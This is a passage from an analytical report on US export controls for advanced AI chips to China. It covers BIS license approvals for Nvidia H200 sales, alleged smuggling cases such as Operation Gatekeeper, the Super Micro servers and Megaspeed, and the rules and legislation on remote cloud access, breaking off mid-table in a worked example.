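The results became public on November 19, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records under the Export Control Reform Act. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker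 BYD. In H100 equivalents, the approvals were more than 17 times the three-year cap that the diffusion rule would have set for ordinary buyers in a country such as Poland.

J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports that these approvals covered just 21 applications, so the number of applications is a poor excuse for a hasty review. Nvidia said the process took more than half a year. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, defended the process by noting that BIS had approved only about one chip in four, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That ratio shows that BIS limited quantities, but it is weaker evidence of how closely officials looked at the buyers. Nvidia had applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, and approving a smaller number does not make Tencent a safer customer.

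Chris McGuire, the former official who helped design the first chip controls, doubted that there had been a serious national security review, since more than 30 percent of the chips were for companies the Pentagon considers Chinese military companies. The arithmetic is right for the four named buyers:

(150,000 + 75,000 + 43,000 + 4,000) ÷ 879,868 ≈ 31%

The records show license approvals, however, not the shipments to China that McGuire described. The Pentagon also added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses, and the list does not by itself prohibit exports. But the Pentagon keeps the list and helps review licenses, so its doubts about the companies should not have surprised the government.

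Nvidia's applications also mentioned Maginfra and New Matrix, which Mast called fake companies and suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times found empty offices and connections to sanctioned firms, according to Inquisitr, and neither company answered CNBC's requests for comment. The allegations remain unproven, and Mast did not say for certain that BIS had approved sales to the two companies. Yet the committee said that every application from Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as "low". An end-use check can discover an empty office, and BIS had two officers in Beijing in 2024.

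It is also unclear how many chips arrived. BIS's records from May 11 marked the licenses as approved but not shipped, and Kessler testified in July that very few chips had shipped. In November, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from H200 and related sales in China, about ten times BIS's annual budget, and said it had since stopped shipping H200s there. One industry analyst thought Beijing's reluctance to authorize imports had limited sales, in which case it may have restricted the trade more than the American conditions did.

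### Chinese customers and the draft conditions

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) summarizes what Teter told the committee on December 2, 2026 about how the government had prepared conditions for the H200 sales. Teter said that Kessler sent him proposed national security conditions around early 2026. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and combined their edits into one position. At Kessler's request, he then presented that position on a call with several US agencies.

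The committee concluded that Chinese military companies had "helped write" the conditions. Its summary does not fully support this, because it does not establish that the government accepted the edits. Regulators often ask companies whether a proposed requirement is workable, and a Chinese cloud company knows better than BIS how it could screen its customers. But the conditions were meant to restrain these companies. BIS had also issued the January policy without asking for public comments, so critics of the sales had no comparable chance to respond.

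Teter also confirmed that Chinese buyers had asked Nvidia to use Maginfra and New Matrix as intermediaries. When lawmakers asked about reports that the firms might be smuggling fronts, he questioned whether it mattered if chips were diverted within China. Such diversion did matter under the policy he was helping to shape, because BIS was approving named buyers and requiring them to deny others access to the chips. The Reuters report *WRAPUP 8-Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls* (2026) adds that lawmakers from both parties came away believing that nobody at Nvidia was clearly in charge of export compliance. A BIS reviewer who accepted the company's "low" risk rating was therefore relying on a weak source.

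### Allegations that superiors stopped investigations

Even a bureau with enough agents can fail to enforce a rule if its leaders do not want the case pursued. In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported allegations of such interference at Commerce. Its sources said dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China had almost stopped in 2025. According to the excerpt in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), investigators became so frustrated with interference from Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI. One former official said "cases died inside Commerce."

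Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026) reports that Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false". Three weeks earlier, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reported similar complaints from former officials, who described "chaos" and micromanagement. Lutnick has agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee, on December 17 according to CBS.

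Some of the accusers may have left on bad terms. The person who defended BIS to Bloomberg said that many departing staff were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked. A shortage of agents could also have slowed dozens of cases without any interference. But a shortage does less to explain why investigators turned to the FBI, if their own leaders were the reason, as CBS's sources said. BIS can point to large penalties in the same period, such as the one against Bosch, but that penalty was for supplying Huawei and does not show how BIS handled Nvidia cases.

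One disputed episode involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US and Singaporean authorities are investigating over possible smuggling. Teter told the committee that he spoke to Kessler about the company in 2025 and that Kessler directed him to enforcement officials. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an ongoing investigation. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) alleges that investigators afterwards had to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler. The outlet is little known, and the department has not said who gave such an order. The order could have had an innocent purpose, such as keeping agents from giving a company conflicting messages. But Kessler also negotiated with Nvidia over export licenses, so having to go through him would have given investigators reason to worry about their independence.

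### Who wrote the November 2026 rule

When BIS issued the remote access rule on November 16, it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS staff normally write the bureau's rules, though other departments often comment on drafts and sometimes force changes.

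The government has not explained why it chose Treasury over BIS for the rule. Treasury has experience with sanctions, and BIS had lost many of the people who would normally have drafted such a rule. The White House may also have wanted to bypass the bureau's leaders, though no official has confirmed this. The rule appeared within a week of Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia, while Congress was asking how closely those leaders had worked with the company.

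Under the rule, BIS licensing officers must now review chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as well as applications from data centers with large Chinese customers. BIS will also have to read the monthly reports that exempt companies with US headquarters must file. Most of this work falls to Export Administration, which received little of the new money in 2026.

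## How did restricted chips reach China, and what did the cases show?

Smugglers have mostly bypassed BIS's license review. In several of the largest cases, buyers allegedly told sellers that the chips would stay in the United States or go to Southeast Asia, where the sale needed no license, and then sent them on to China. Prosecutors have described these schemes in court papers since late 2025. Some defendants have pleaded guilty, but much of the rest has not been proven in court.

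### How responsibility passes from seller to seller

Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, which sells the finished servers to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor sells them to a data center company, which secretly ships them to China.

The data center company has broken the law whether or not it knew the rules. The other three companies sent nothing to China, so BIS would usually have to prove knowledge to punish them. The distributor can say its customer lied, the server maker can say it screened the distributor, and Nvidia can say it screened the server maker. The company that is easiest to hold liable may therefore be a front with few assets, while the companies that could pay a large fine have the best defenses.

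According to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he could not be held accountable for which companies his customers sold chips to. The law partly supports him, since no seller has to guarantee every later resale. But a seller still has to look into red flags about its customer's customers. If a distributor with a few small clients orders a thousand servers, for example, the server maker has to ask who they are for.

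Sellers often rely on a signed statement in which the buyer names the end user or says the chips will not go to China. The statement helps protect the seller only if the seller has no reason to doubt it, so sellers have little incentive to look for reasons to doubt it.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper in December 2025. According to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and the recipients. More than $50 million came from China by wire transfer, so a bank may have had a better chance of noticing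 the scheme than the chips' original seller. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for February 18, 2026.

Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) summarized the charges as separate conspiracies with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company, among others. In the complaint against Gong, prosecutors allege that intermediaries bought the chips by claiming they were for American customers or for countries that needed no license. They also allege that workers at US warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake brand, and that the export papers listed the chips as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped organize inspections of the relabeled goods and discussed a false story to get detained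 goods released.

A company that sells chips to an American buyer for use in America doesn't need an export license. It can refuse a suspicious order, but it has no legal duty to trace the buyer's parent company as an exporter would. The first official with a clear chance to stop the Gatekeeper shipments was probably a customs or export enforcement agent looking at a mislabeled box.

In the same month, the Trump administration decided to allow licensed sales to China of the H200, one of the two smuggled models, even though one of the prosecutors had just described the smuggled chips as "the building blocks of AI superiority". The decision does not excuse Hsu, who had no license and falsified the paperwork.

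### The Super Micro servers

The largest criminal case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* does not name the manufacturer, but Freifeld (2026) does in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

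Prosecutors allege that the three men directed a company in Southeast Asia to order the servers and pose as the end user. It bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Many of the servers went from the United States to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan and then to the Southeast Asian company, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Those were the last weeks before exporters expected to need licenses under the diffusion rule, though the timing may be a coincidence.

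Super Micro's compliance staff audited the customer's warehouse in August 2025. According to prosecutors, they found thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of machines that were already in China. Sun and another broker later prepared some of these dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. A surveillance camera recorded them moving labels and serial numbers.

An inspector who opens a random sample of boxes and switches on the machines would probably catch a scheme like this, though one who only counts boxes could miss it. The government has too few inspectors to do that at many sites. A manufacturer can check more thoroughly because it has its own record of serial numbers and engineers who know the product. In this case, though, the compliance staff would also have had to suspect one of the company's founders. Prosecutors describe the compliance staff as targets of the deception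 and have not charged the company in the indictment.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that they included conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. The fourth was obstruction of justice, according to the journalist Ron Patel (2026) in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Patel also reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

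### Front companies and a signed promise

The Thailand case is smaller and simpler. In October 2023, Tommy Shad English allegedly told a California hardware company that he represented a Thai firm and ordered 750 servers for about $170 million. According to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed*, 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a license for export to China, and English signed certifications that the equipment was not going there. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* names Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly as the other defendants. Kim (2026), in *Trio Charged By Feds Over Plot To Smuggle AI Tech To China*, reported that prosecutors in Georgia announced the charges in March 2026 and accused the men of using Thai intermediaries to hide the real buyers.

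On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of another California technology company. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) values the servers he allegedly smuggled to China at more than $300 million. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) names him as Greg Lui and his company as Earthmade Computer, and dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024. If the allegations are true, the authorities took about two years to make an arrest, and by then Nvidia's customers had moved on to a newer generation of chips.

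Singapore and Taiwan have also brought cases. Singapore is treating one as fraud, alleging that the defendants lied to suppliers about who they were to get servers with Nvidia chips, then rerouted the servers to China. Alan Wei, an executive at the technology company Aperia Group, pleaded not guilty in July 2026 (Hess, 2026, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*). This appears to be the $390 million case that Anthropic cited in its comment on the diffusion rule. In August, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over an alleged scheme to export AI servers (Prior, 2026, *Super Micro (NASDAQ: SMCI) Stock Price Slides*).

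### Megaspeed

Singapore and the United States are both investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. This case is harder to judge because the company's suppliers may have needed a license even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia.

BIS introduced its headquarters test in October 2023. About three weeks later, according to New York Times reporting that McGuire summarizes, Megaspeed's ownership passed from a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, then one of its executives, to a new Singapore company. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, though it had no customers and had never run a data center. At the end of 2023, it had $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in total assets.

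Megaspeed then won a large commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars in financing and spent billions on AI chips. Even a $2 billion purchase would have been about 60 times its assets at the end of 2023:

2,000 ÷ 33 ≈ 61

Suppliers shipped the chips to Megaspeed without a license because it was formally a Singaporean company. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies that bought from Nvidia kept supplying it.

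McGuire suspects that Megaspeed was a Chinese shell company. As a designer of the original chip controls, he has reason to want strict enforcement, but the dates and accounts he cites are specific enough for investigators to check. Megaspeed's small balance sheet and the Alibaba contract do not show that chips went to China. A new cloud company may well borrow against a large customer's promise to rent its machines, and before November 2026 BIS did not treat renting chips to a Chinese company as an export.

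The change of ownership is more suspicious. If a Chinese company really controlled Megaspeed, its suppliers needed licenses even for chips that never left Singapore or Malaysia. A supplier that noticed the transfer would have had good reason to ask who was behind the new owner and where the money came from. Nvidia had a particular opportunity to ask because it was deciding whether to certify Megaspeed.

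One of Megaspeed's main suppliers was Aivres, the US affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Aivres may have been among the companies that continued to supply Megaspeed after June 2025. Anyone in the United States could sell chips to Aivres without a license because US export controls do not prohibit sales to Chinese-owned companies there. Aivres could then have exported servers to a Singaporean customer, also without a license, provided the customer was not really Chinese.

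The suspended affiliates rule would not have closed this gap, because it covered only foreign companies. Screening a server maker's foreign customers would not have closed it either if the server maker itself belonged to a Chinese group. To stop such purchases, the US government would have to restrict some sales within the United States, which would go beyond ordinary export control. It could instead focus on the point when the Chinese-owned company sends the servers abroad.

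Neither country's authorities have established publicly that Megaspeed diverted chips.

### How many chips reached China?

The court cases give sums of money, which can be turned into a rough number of chips. The Thai order works out at about $227,000 per server. With eight chips in each, as in a standard H100 server, that is about $28,000 per chip:

170,000,000 ÷ 750 ÷ 8 ≈ 28,000

At that price, the American cases in which prosecutors describe actual shipments come to:

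| Case | Value | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, including attempted exports | $160 million | 5,700 |
| Earthmade Computer | $300 million | 10,700 |
| Super Micro servers, late April to mid-May 2025 | $510 million | 18,200 |
| Super Micro servers, all purchases by the front company | $2.5 billion | 89,300 |

The total is about 35,000 chips if we count only the $510 million for Super Micro, and about 106,000 if we count everything the front company bought. The true number for these cases may be lower, because some of the servers contained newer, more expensive chips. If the average price was twice as high, the range would be about 17,000 to 53,000.

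These figures cover only the schemes that American prosecutors charged. They exclude Megaspeed, the cases in Singapore and Taiwan, and any smuggling that went undetected.

The South China Morning Post's single-source estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips, published after BIS's May 2026 guidance, covered purchases by Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China, whether or not the chips later reached China. Many of them may still be in Malaysian data centers, where their owners can use them without smuggling them. Adding the estimate to the numbers from the court cases could also count some chips twice, since a subsidiary might buy chips abroad and then send them to China.

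A more reliable estimate would start from Nvidia's sales records. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to each data center in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, then compare those deliveries with the chips still there. Counting boxes in a warehouse would not be enough. Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed alone, and McGuire considered his answers evasive.

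BIS approved more than 879,000 chips for China in 2026, about eight times the highest total from the American smuggling cases. Nvidia's revenue from H200 and related sales there reached $2.4 billion in a single quarter, close to the value of everything the front company in the Super Micro case allegedly bought over two years. But licensed chips go to named buyers under conditions, and some smuggled chips were models that BIS was not approving for China, including Nvidia's more advanced B200.

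### How Nvidia's account changed

For most of 2025, Nvidia denied that diversion was a meaningful problem. When the Gatekeeper charges became public that December, it said it had received no credible tips about "phantom" data centers, which exist mainly to make a purchase look legitimate. According to Patel, Nvidia has also said repeatedly that it follows the rules and cannot see what happens to hardware outside authorized channels. If it cannot see what happens to those chips, it has little basis for denying that they are being diverted.

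At the Senate hearing, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He told the senators that he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025, when Nvidia was still playing it down. Elizabeth Warren accused him of having "repeatedly lied" to the public and to investors (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

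Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), is more cautious. He writes that he believes Nvidia sold no restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China." But the EAR's standard of knowledge is broader than belief, so Nvidia could have sincerely trusted a customer and still have broken the rules if it ignored enough red flags. Huang also writes that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. This may be true of him, but someone at Nvidia had enough doubts to put Megaspeed on the "do not sell" list.

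Lawmakers struggled to find out who at Nvidia was supposed to act on such doubts. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had told them on December 1 that Tim Teter, the general counsel, was really in charge of export compliance. A day later, Teter told them that it "really wasn't him." The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said Nvidia probably had the controls of a video game chip company, according to *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say*. He also said Teter knew the answers to the committee's questions and described customers' ties to the Chinese government in detail. If so, Nvidia's main problem was that no one was clearly responsible for acting on the information it had.

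These were lawmakers' accounts of closed interviews, and members of both parties had political reasons to be hard on Nvidia. But Nvidia's response supports part of the criticism. Huang testified that the company already had a global export compliance team and had since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. Its board had formed a committee on national security and export controls. Nvidia had earned billions from sales abroad for years before making these changes, so it could easily have paid for them earlier.

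Nvidia's best defense is that the smugglers worked hard to deceive their suppliers. In the Super Micro case, they allegedly used fake machines to fool auditors who were there in person. Huang argued that no company could stop smuggling alone and offered to share more information with the government. Nvidia has also developed software to help detect diverted chips.

Prosecutors have not charged Huang or Nvidia in any of the cases described here. This counts in Nvidia's favor but is not conclusive while the Megaspeed investigation is open, especially given allegations that Commerce officials impeded inquiries into Nvidia chips. Senators signaled that they would continue their own investigation. Mollman and Feldman report that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records, and that other senators raised the possibility of subpoenaing its board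 members.

### Licenses for five more countries

The government's main response to diversion came on November 16, 2026, as part of the remote access rule. Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. BIS exempted shipments to qualifying companies headquartered in the US, so an American cloud company can still equip its own data center in Malaysia without a license.

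The requirement would have made the Thailand plan harder, because English would have had to persuade government reviewers as well as a salesperson, who could have asked why a little-known Thai firm wanted 750 servers. Megaspeed's suppliers would also have had to apply for a license, whoever owned the company. The requirement partly closes the gap that Aivres used. A Chinese-owned business in the United States can still buy chips, but it can no longer freely send them to Singapore. In Gatekeeper, by contrast, prosecutors say the participants hid the goods inside ordinary-looking exports, and people already lying about what they are shipping will not apply for a license.

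Smugglers can also move their front companies to countries outside the five. BIS would then have to add those countries one by one, or return to something like the worldwide requirement it had just removed. A short list is easier on exporters, but it means BIS responds to routes that smugglers may already have used for a year or two.

Honest buyers in the five countries can reasonably object to the license requirement. Singapore, for example, was prosecuting alleged chip fraud well before Washington imposed it, yet Singaporean companies now have to wait for a license while American competitors nearby may not. Chip makers similarly objected that the diffusion rule would favor a few large American cloud companies over everyone else.

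BIS can defend the exemption by arguing that it is easier to demand records from a company with headquarters and assets in the United States. None of the cases above involves one of the big American cloud companies diverting its own chips. But an American address alone is weak evidence that a company will comply. Hao Global was in Texas, Earthmade Computer was in California, and the man accused of leading the largest scheme helped to found a major American manufacturer. How well the exemption works will therefore depend on how strictly BIS decides who qualifies and whether anyone reads the monthly reports that exempt companies must file.

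The first effects went beyond what the rule required. By late November, Nvidia had told Dell, Super Micro and other hardware partners to suspend deliveries of its advanced AI servers to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries, according to Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026). For a legitimate data center that already has a building and a power contract, such a pause can cost more than the license paperwork.

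The freeze also weakens Huang's argument that he could not answer for his customers' customers. Nvidia may not be able to see every resale, but server makers have reason to follow its instructions because they depend on it for chips. When Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "do not sell" list in June 2025, it could have asked server makers to stop supplying Megaspeed too.

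## Can cloud providers tell who is using their chips?

A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's best chips can rent them from a data center abroad, and until November 2026 it could usually do so legally. *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the data center contractor Introl, describes two such deals. INF Tech, a Chinese firm, rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, through an Indonesian data center. Tencent secured the use of 15,000 through contracts worth $1.2 billion with Datasection, a Japanese provider. Neither deal required mislabeled shipments or a fake end user. Large rentals like these now need a license, so data center operators have to know who their customers are, who owns those customers and sometimes what they are computing.

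### Why renting was not exporting

Export law covers goods, software and technology that cross a border. The EAR defines technology as the information needed to develop, make or use a product. When a company in Shanghai rents a thousand H100s in Malaysia, the chips stay there, and the company sends instructions and gets results back over the internet. If it trains a model and downloads the weights, something valuable does leave Malaysia, but the customer takes it out, not the cloud provider.

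Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarizes three BIS advisory opinions. In 2009 BIS advised that a company supplying computing power was not the exporter when a customer exported data it had produced with that power. In 2011 it advised that a cloud provider did not need licenses for foreign IT staff who could see controlled data on its network. In 2014 it advised that letting customers use a program online, without downloading it, was not an export of the program.

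These opinions helped the online software business grow, because companies did not have to treat each customer's session as a possible export. They suited AI chips poorly. BIS wrote the first one 13 years before it controlled the chips. Latham & Watkins note that each opinion answered a question about particular facts and was not meant as a general rule for the cloud. But BIS did not withdraw them. In January 2026, BIS still did not regard cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

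The resulting policy was hard to defend. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license to buy one H100 but not to rent ten thousand. Renting required a license only if the operator had knowledge that the chips would be used for work on weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence.

### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

The Commerce Department's first attempt to make cloud companies identify their customers was mainly about hacking. In January 2021, President Trump signed an order about foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and disappeared before investigators could trace them. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule covering both issues.

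The proposal covered American providers of infrastructure as a service, which rent out computing power, storage or networks for customers to run their own software on. Each provider would have needed a written program for finding out which customers were foreign and verifying their identities. The provider would have had to record each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and the IP addresses it connected from. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify the people who controlled it or owned at least 25 percent of it.

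Many providers also sell through foreign resellers, which buy capacity in bulk and rent it to their own customers. These resellers would have had to run identification programs too, and American providers would have had to stop dealing with any that refused.

A provider would have had to tell Commerce within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Biden's order provisionally set the threshold for a large model at 10^26 computing operations, the figure BIS later used for its control on model weights.

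Cloud companies and trade associations objected to the cost of checking customers. A customer can open a cloud account in minutes with a credit card, and small providers had no staff to examine passports and company registers. They also objected on privacy grounds, since European customers in particular might prefer a local provider to an American one that collected personal records for the US government. The companies pointed out that when they sold through a reseller, their contract was with the reseller and they often did not know who its customers were.

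The proposal was modeled on banking, where customer identification programs have been compulsory for two decades. The industry thought the comparison was unfair, and Morgan Lewis later made the same objection for data centers. The comparison is imperfect because cloud companies had no equivalent of the banks' reporting system. Banks can report suspicious customers to the Treasury, which can compare reports from different banks, and the law protects banks from lawsuits over what they report. But banks also complained about the cost of customer checks and then learned to do them, and a company renting thousands of AI chips is much easier to investigate than someone renting one server for an afternoon. The cost objection is therefore weak for the large accounts that matter to chip controls, though it is convincing for small ones.

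The proposal also applied only to American providers and their resellers, so an Indonesian or Japanese company that owned its own chips could have ignored it. This gap mattered more for chips than for hacking.

Commerce did not finish the rule before Biden left office. On his first day back, Trump revoked the 2023 order that called for the reports on training runs, but he kept his own 2021 order. Customer checks returned in other forms. In May 2025, BIS told chip sellers to treat it as a red flag if a cloud company could not affirm that its users were headquartered outside China. Morgan Lewis found that the administration was also writing many of the diffusion rule's customer checks into individual deals, such as licenses for chips going to the Middle East. The 2026 policy on H200 sales to China included a similar condition.

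### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress tried to solve the legal problem directly. The House of Representatives passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced their own version, S. 3519, in December 2025. The Senate was still considering it in June 2026.

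The House bill adds remote access to the activities BIS can license and punish, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The access can be "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". The wording leaves unclear whether the user or the provider has to be negligent, which makes a large difference to a cloud company.

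Supporters argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. Representative Moolenaar said the bill would make "cloud compute" subject to export controls "just like physical chips." Senator Dave McCormick, one of the sponsors, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign companies train models on American chips over a network. In *AI Export Controls*, the American Action Forum, a think tank that usually prefers light regulation, also described cloud access as a gap in the chip rules.

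Oracle led the opposition. In *How we win*, Glueck (2026) argued that the United States would lead in AI only if its companies grew faster than their Chinese competitors, as Huawei had outgrown Western suppliers of 5G equipment. Glueck accepted controls on Chinese military and intelligence users, sanctioned companies and smuggling networks, but wanted the government to "stop there". Glueck claimed that the bill would shut American companies out of 30 to 45 percent of the world market and make American dominance "mathematically impossible". The essay gives no calculation, and Glueck's earlier estimate that the diffusion rule would shrink the market by 80 percent was far too high.

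Glueck also wrote that the bill "prohibits all cloud services" for Chinese customers, whatever their business. But as Latham & Watkins explain, the House bill prohibits nothing by itself. BIS would first have to decide which items, users and purposes needed a license. The Senate version also specifically mentions training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or surveillance, so it distinguishes between kinds of computing more than Glueck's essay suggests.

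But the authority could extend to any item under the EAR, from a chip to an engineering program, and to any foreign person, including a Japanese engineer or a German hospital. Companies would have to trust BIS to use only a small part of it. Glueck was also right that the authority could apply inconsistently to subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A subsidiary in Singapore would be a foreign person, whereas one incorporated in Virginia normally would not, even if both did the same work for the same parent.

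Oracle's business with ByteDance is a good reason to doubt the market forecast, but anyone can check the complaint about breadth against the bill.

### How the November 2026 rule reaches rented chips

Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS went ahead under existing law. The remote access rule controls the physical chips according to how a data center will use them, without declaring renting to be an export. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it has knowledge that the data center will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country.

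The new requirement depends on who the customer is, so it can apply to a data center in Japan, Brazil or Germany. Johnson describes the rule as covering data centers in countries under US arms embargoes, but exporters already needed a license to send chips there.

An exporter's liability depends on what it knew, or had reason to know, at the time of the sale. According to Morgan Lewis, an exporter accepted a $140 million penalty in July 2025 in the first settlement based on "reason to know". A chip supplier therefore can't protect itself by not asking who rents the machines.

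**Volume.** A significant volume means more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Divided by the H100's TPP, this comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 758

Ninety-five servers with eight H100s each, or 760 chips, would exceed the limit. So would about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 200 of its GB300s, so three 72-chip GB300 racks would be enough.

Companies cannot train today's most advanced models with so little. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 758 H100s more than five years, even at 40 percent of their top 8-bit speed. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.79 million hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100:

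2,790,000 ÷ 758 ÷ 24 ≈ 153 days

A Chinese customer just under the limit could therefore repeat that run in about five months. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips were around seven times the limit, and Tencent's 15,000 were around 45 times.

The limit is also low compared with BIS's earlier guidance. In May 2025 BIS told suppliers to look more closely at data centers of 10 megawatts or more. Ninety-five H100 servers draw about one megawatt, not counting cooling, so a data center too small for extra scrutiny under that guidance could now need a license.

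An operator has to add up the computing power it provides across data centers that work as a single system, sharing resources, balancing work and copying data between them. It can't put 500 chips in each of two connected buildings and count them separately.

**Ultimate parent.** BIS decides whether a customer counts as Chinese by the same headquarters test that it applies to chip buyers.

A data center that has no large Chinese customers when it buys its chips may take some on a year later. This counts as an in-country transfer even if the server stays on the same rack, and BIS requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a license at that point. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies to whoever holds the chips, including a company that had no part in the original sale.

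**Existing services.** Operators that were already over the limit have the 90 days to February 17, 2027, to get a license.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network plays next. BIS said these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption should help companies such as ByteDance, and therefore Oracle.

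An operator also cannot avoid the requirement by putting American chips into a foreign-made server. The EAR often exempts foreign products with only a small share of American content, but not in this case. The requirement also applies to American cloud companies, which are exempt only from the separate license requirement for chips sent to five countries.

BIS will decide on these licenses case by case, but it presumes denial when Chinese companies outside China want to buy the chips. The difference is defensible because an operator can cut off a tenant more easily than anyone can take back a chip, though cutting off the tenant doesn't recover a model it has already trained and downloaded.

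### One data center with mixed customers

Suppose a Japanese company runs a data center with 4,000 H100s and has five customers:

| Customer | Chips rented | TPP | What the operator knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car maker in Nagoya | 1,400 | 22.2 million | Headquartered in Japan |
| AI developer in Beijing | 500 | 7.9 million | Headquartered in China |
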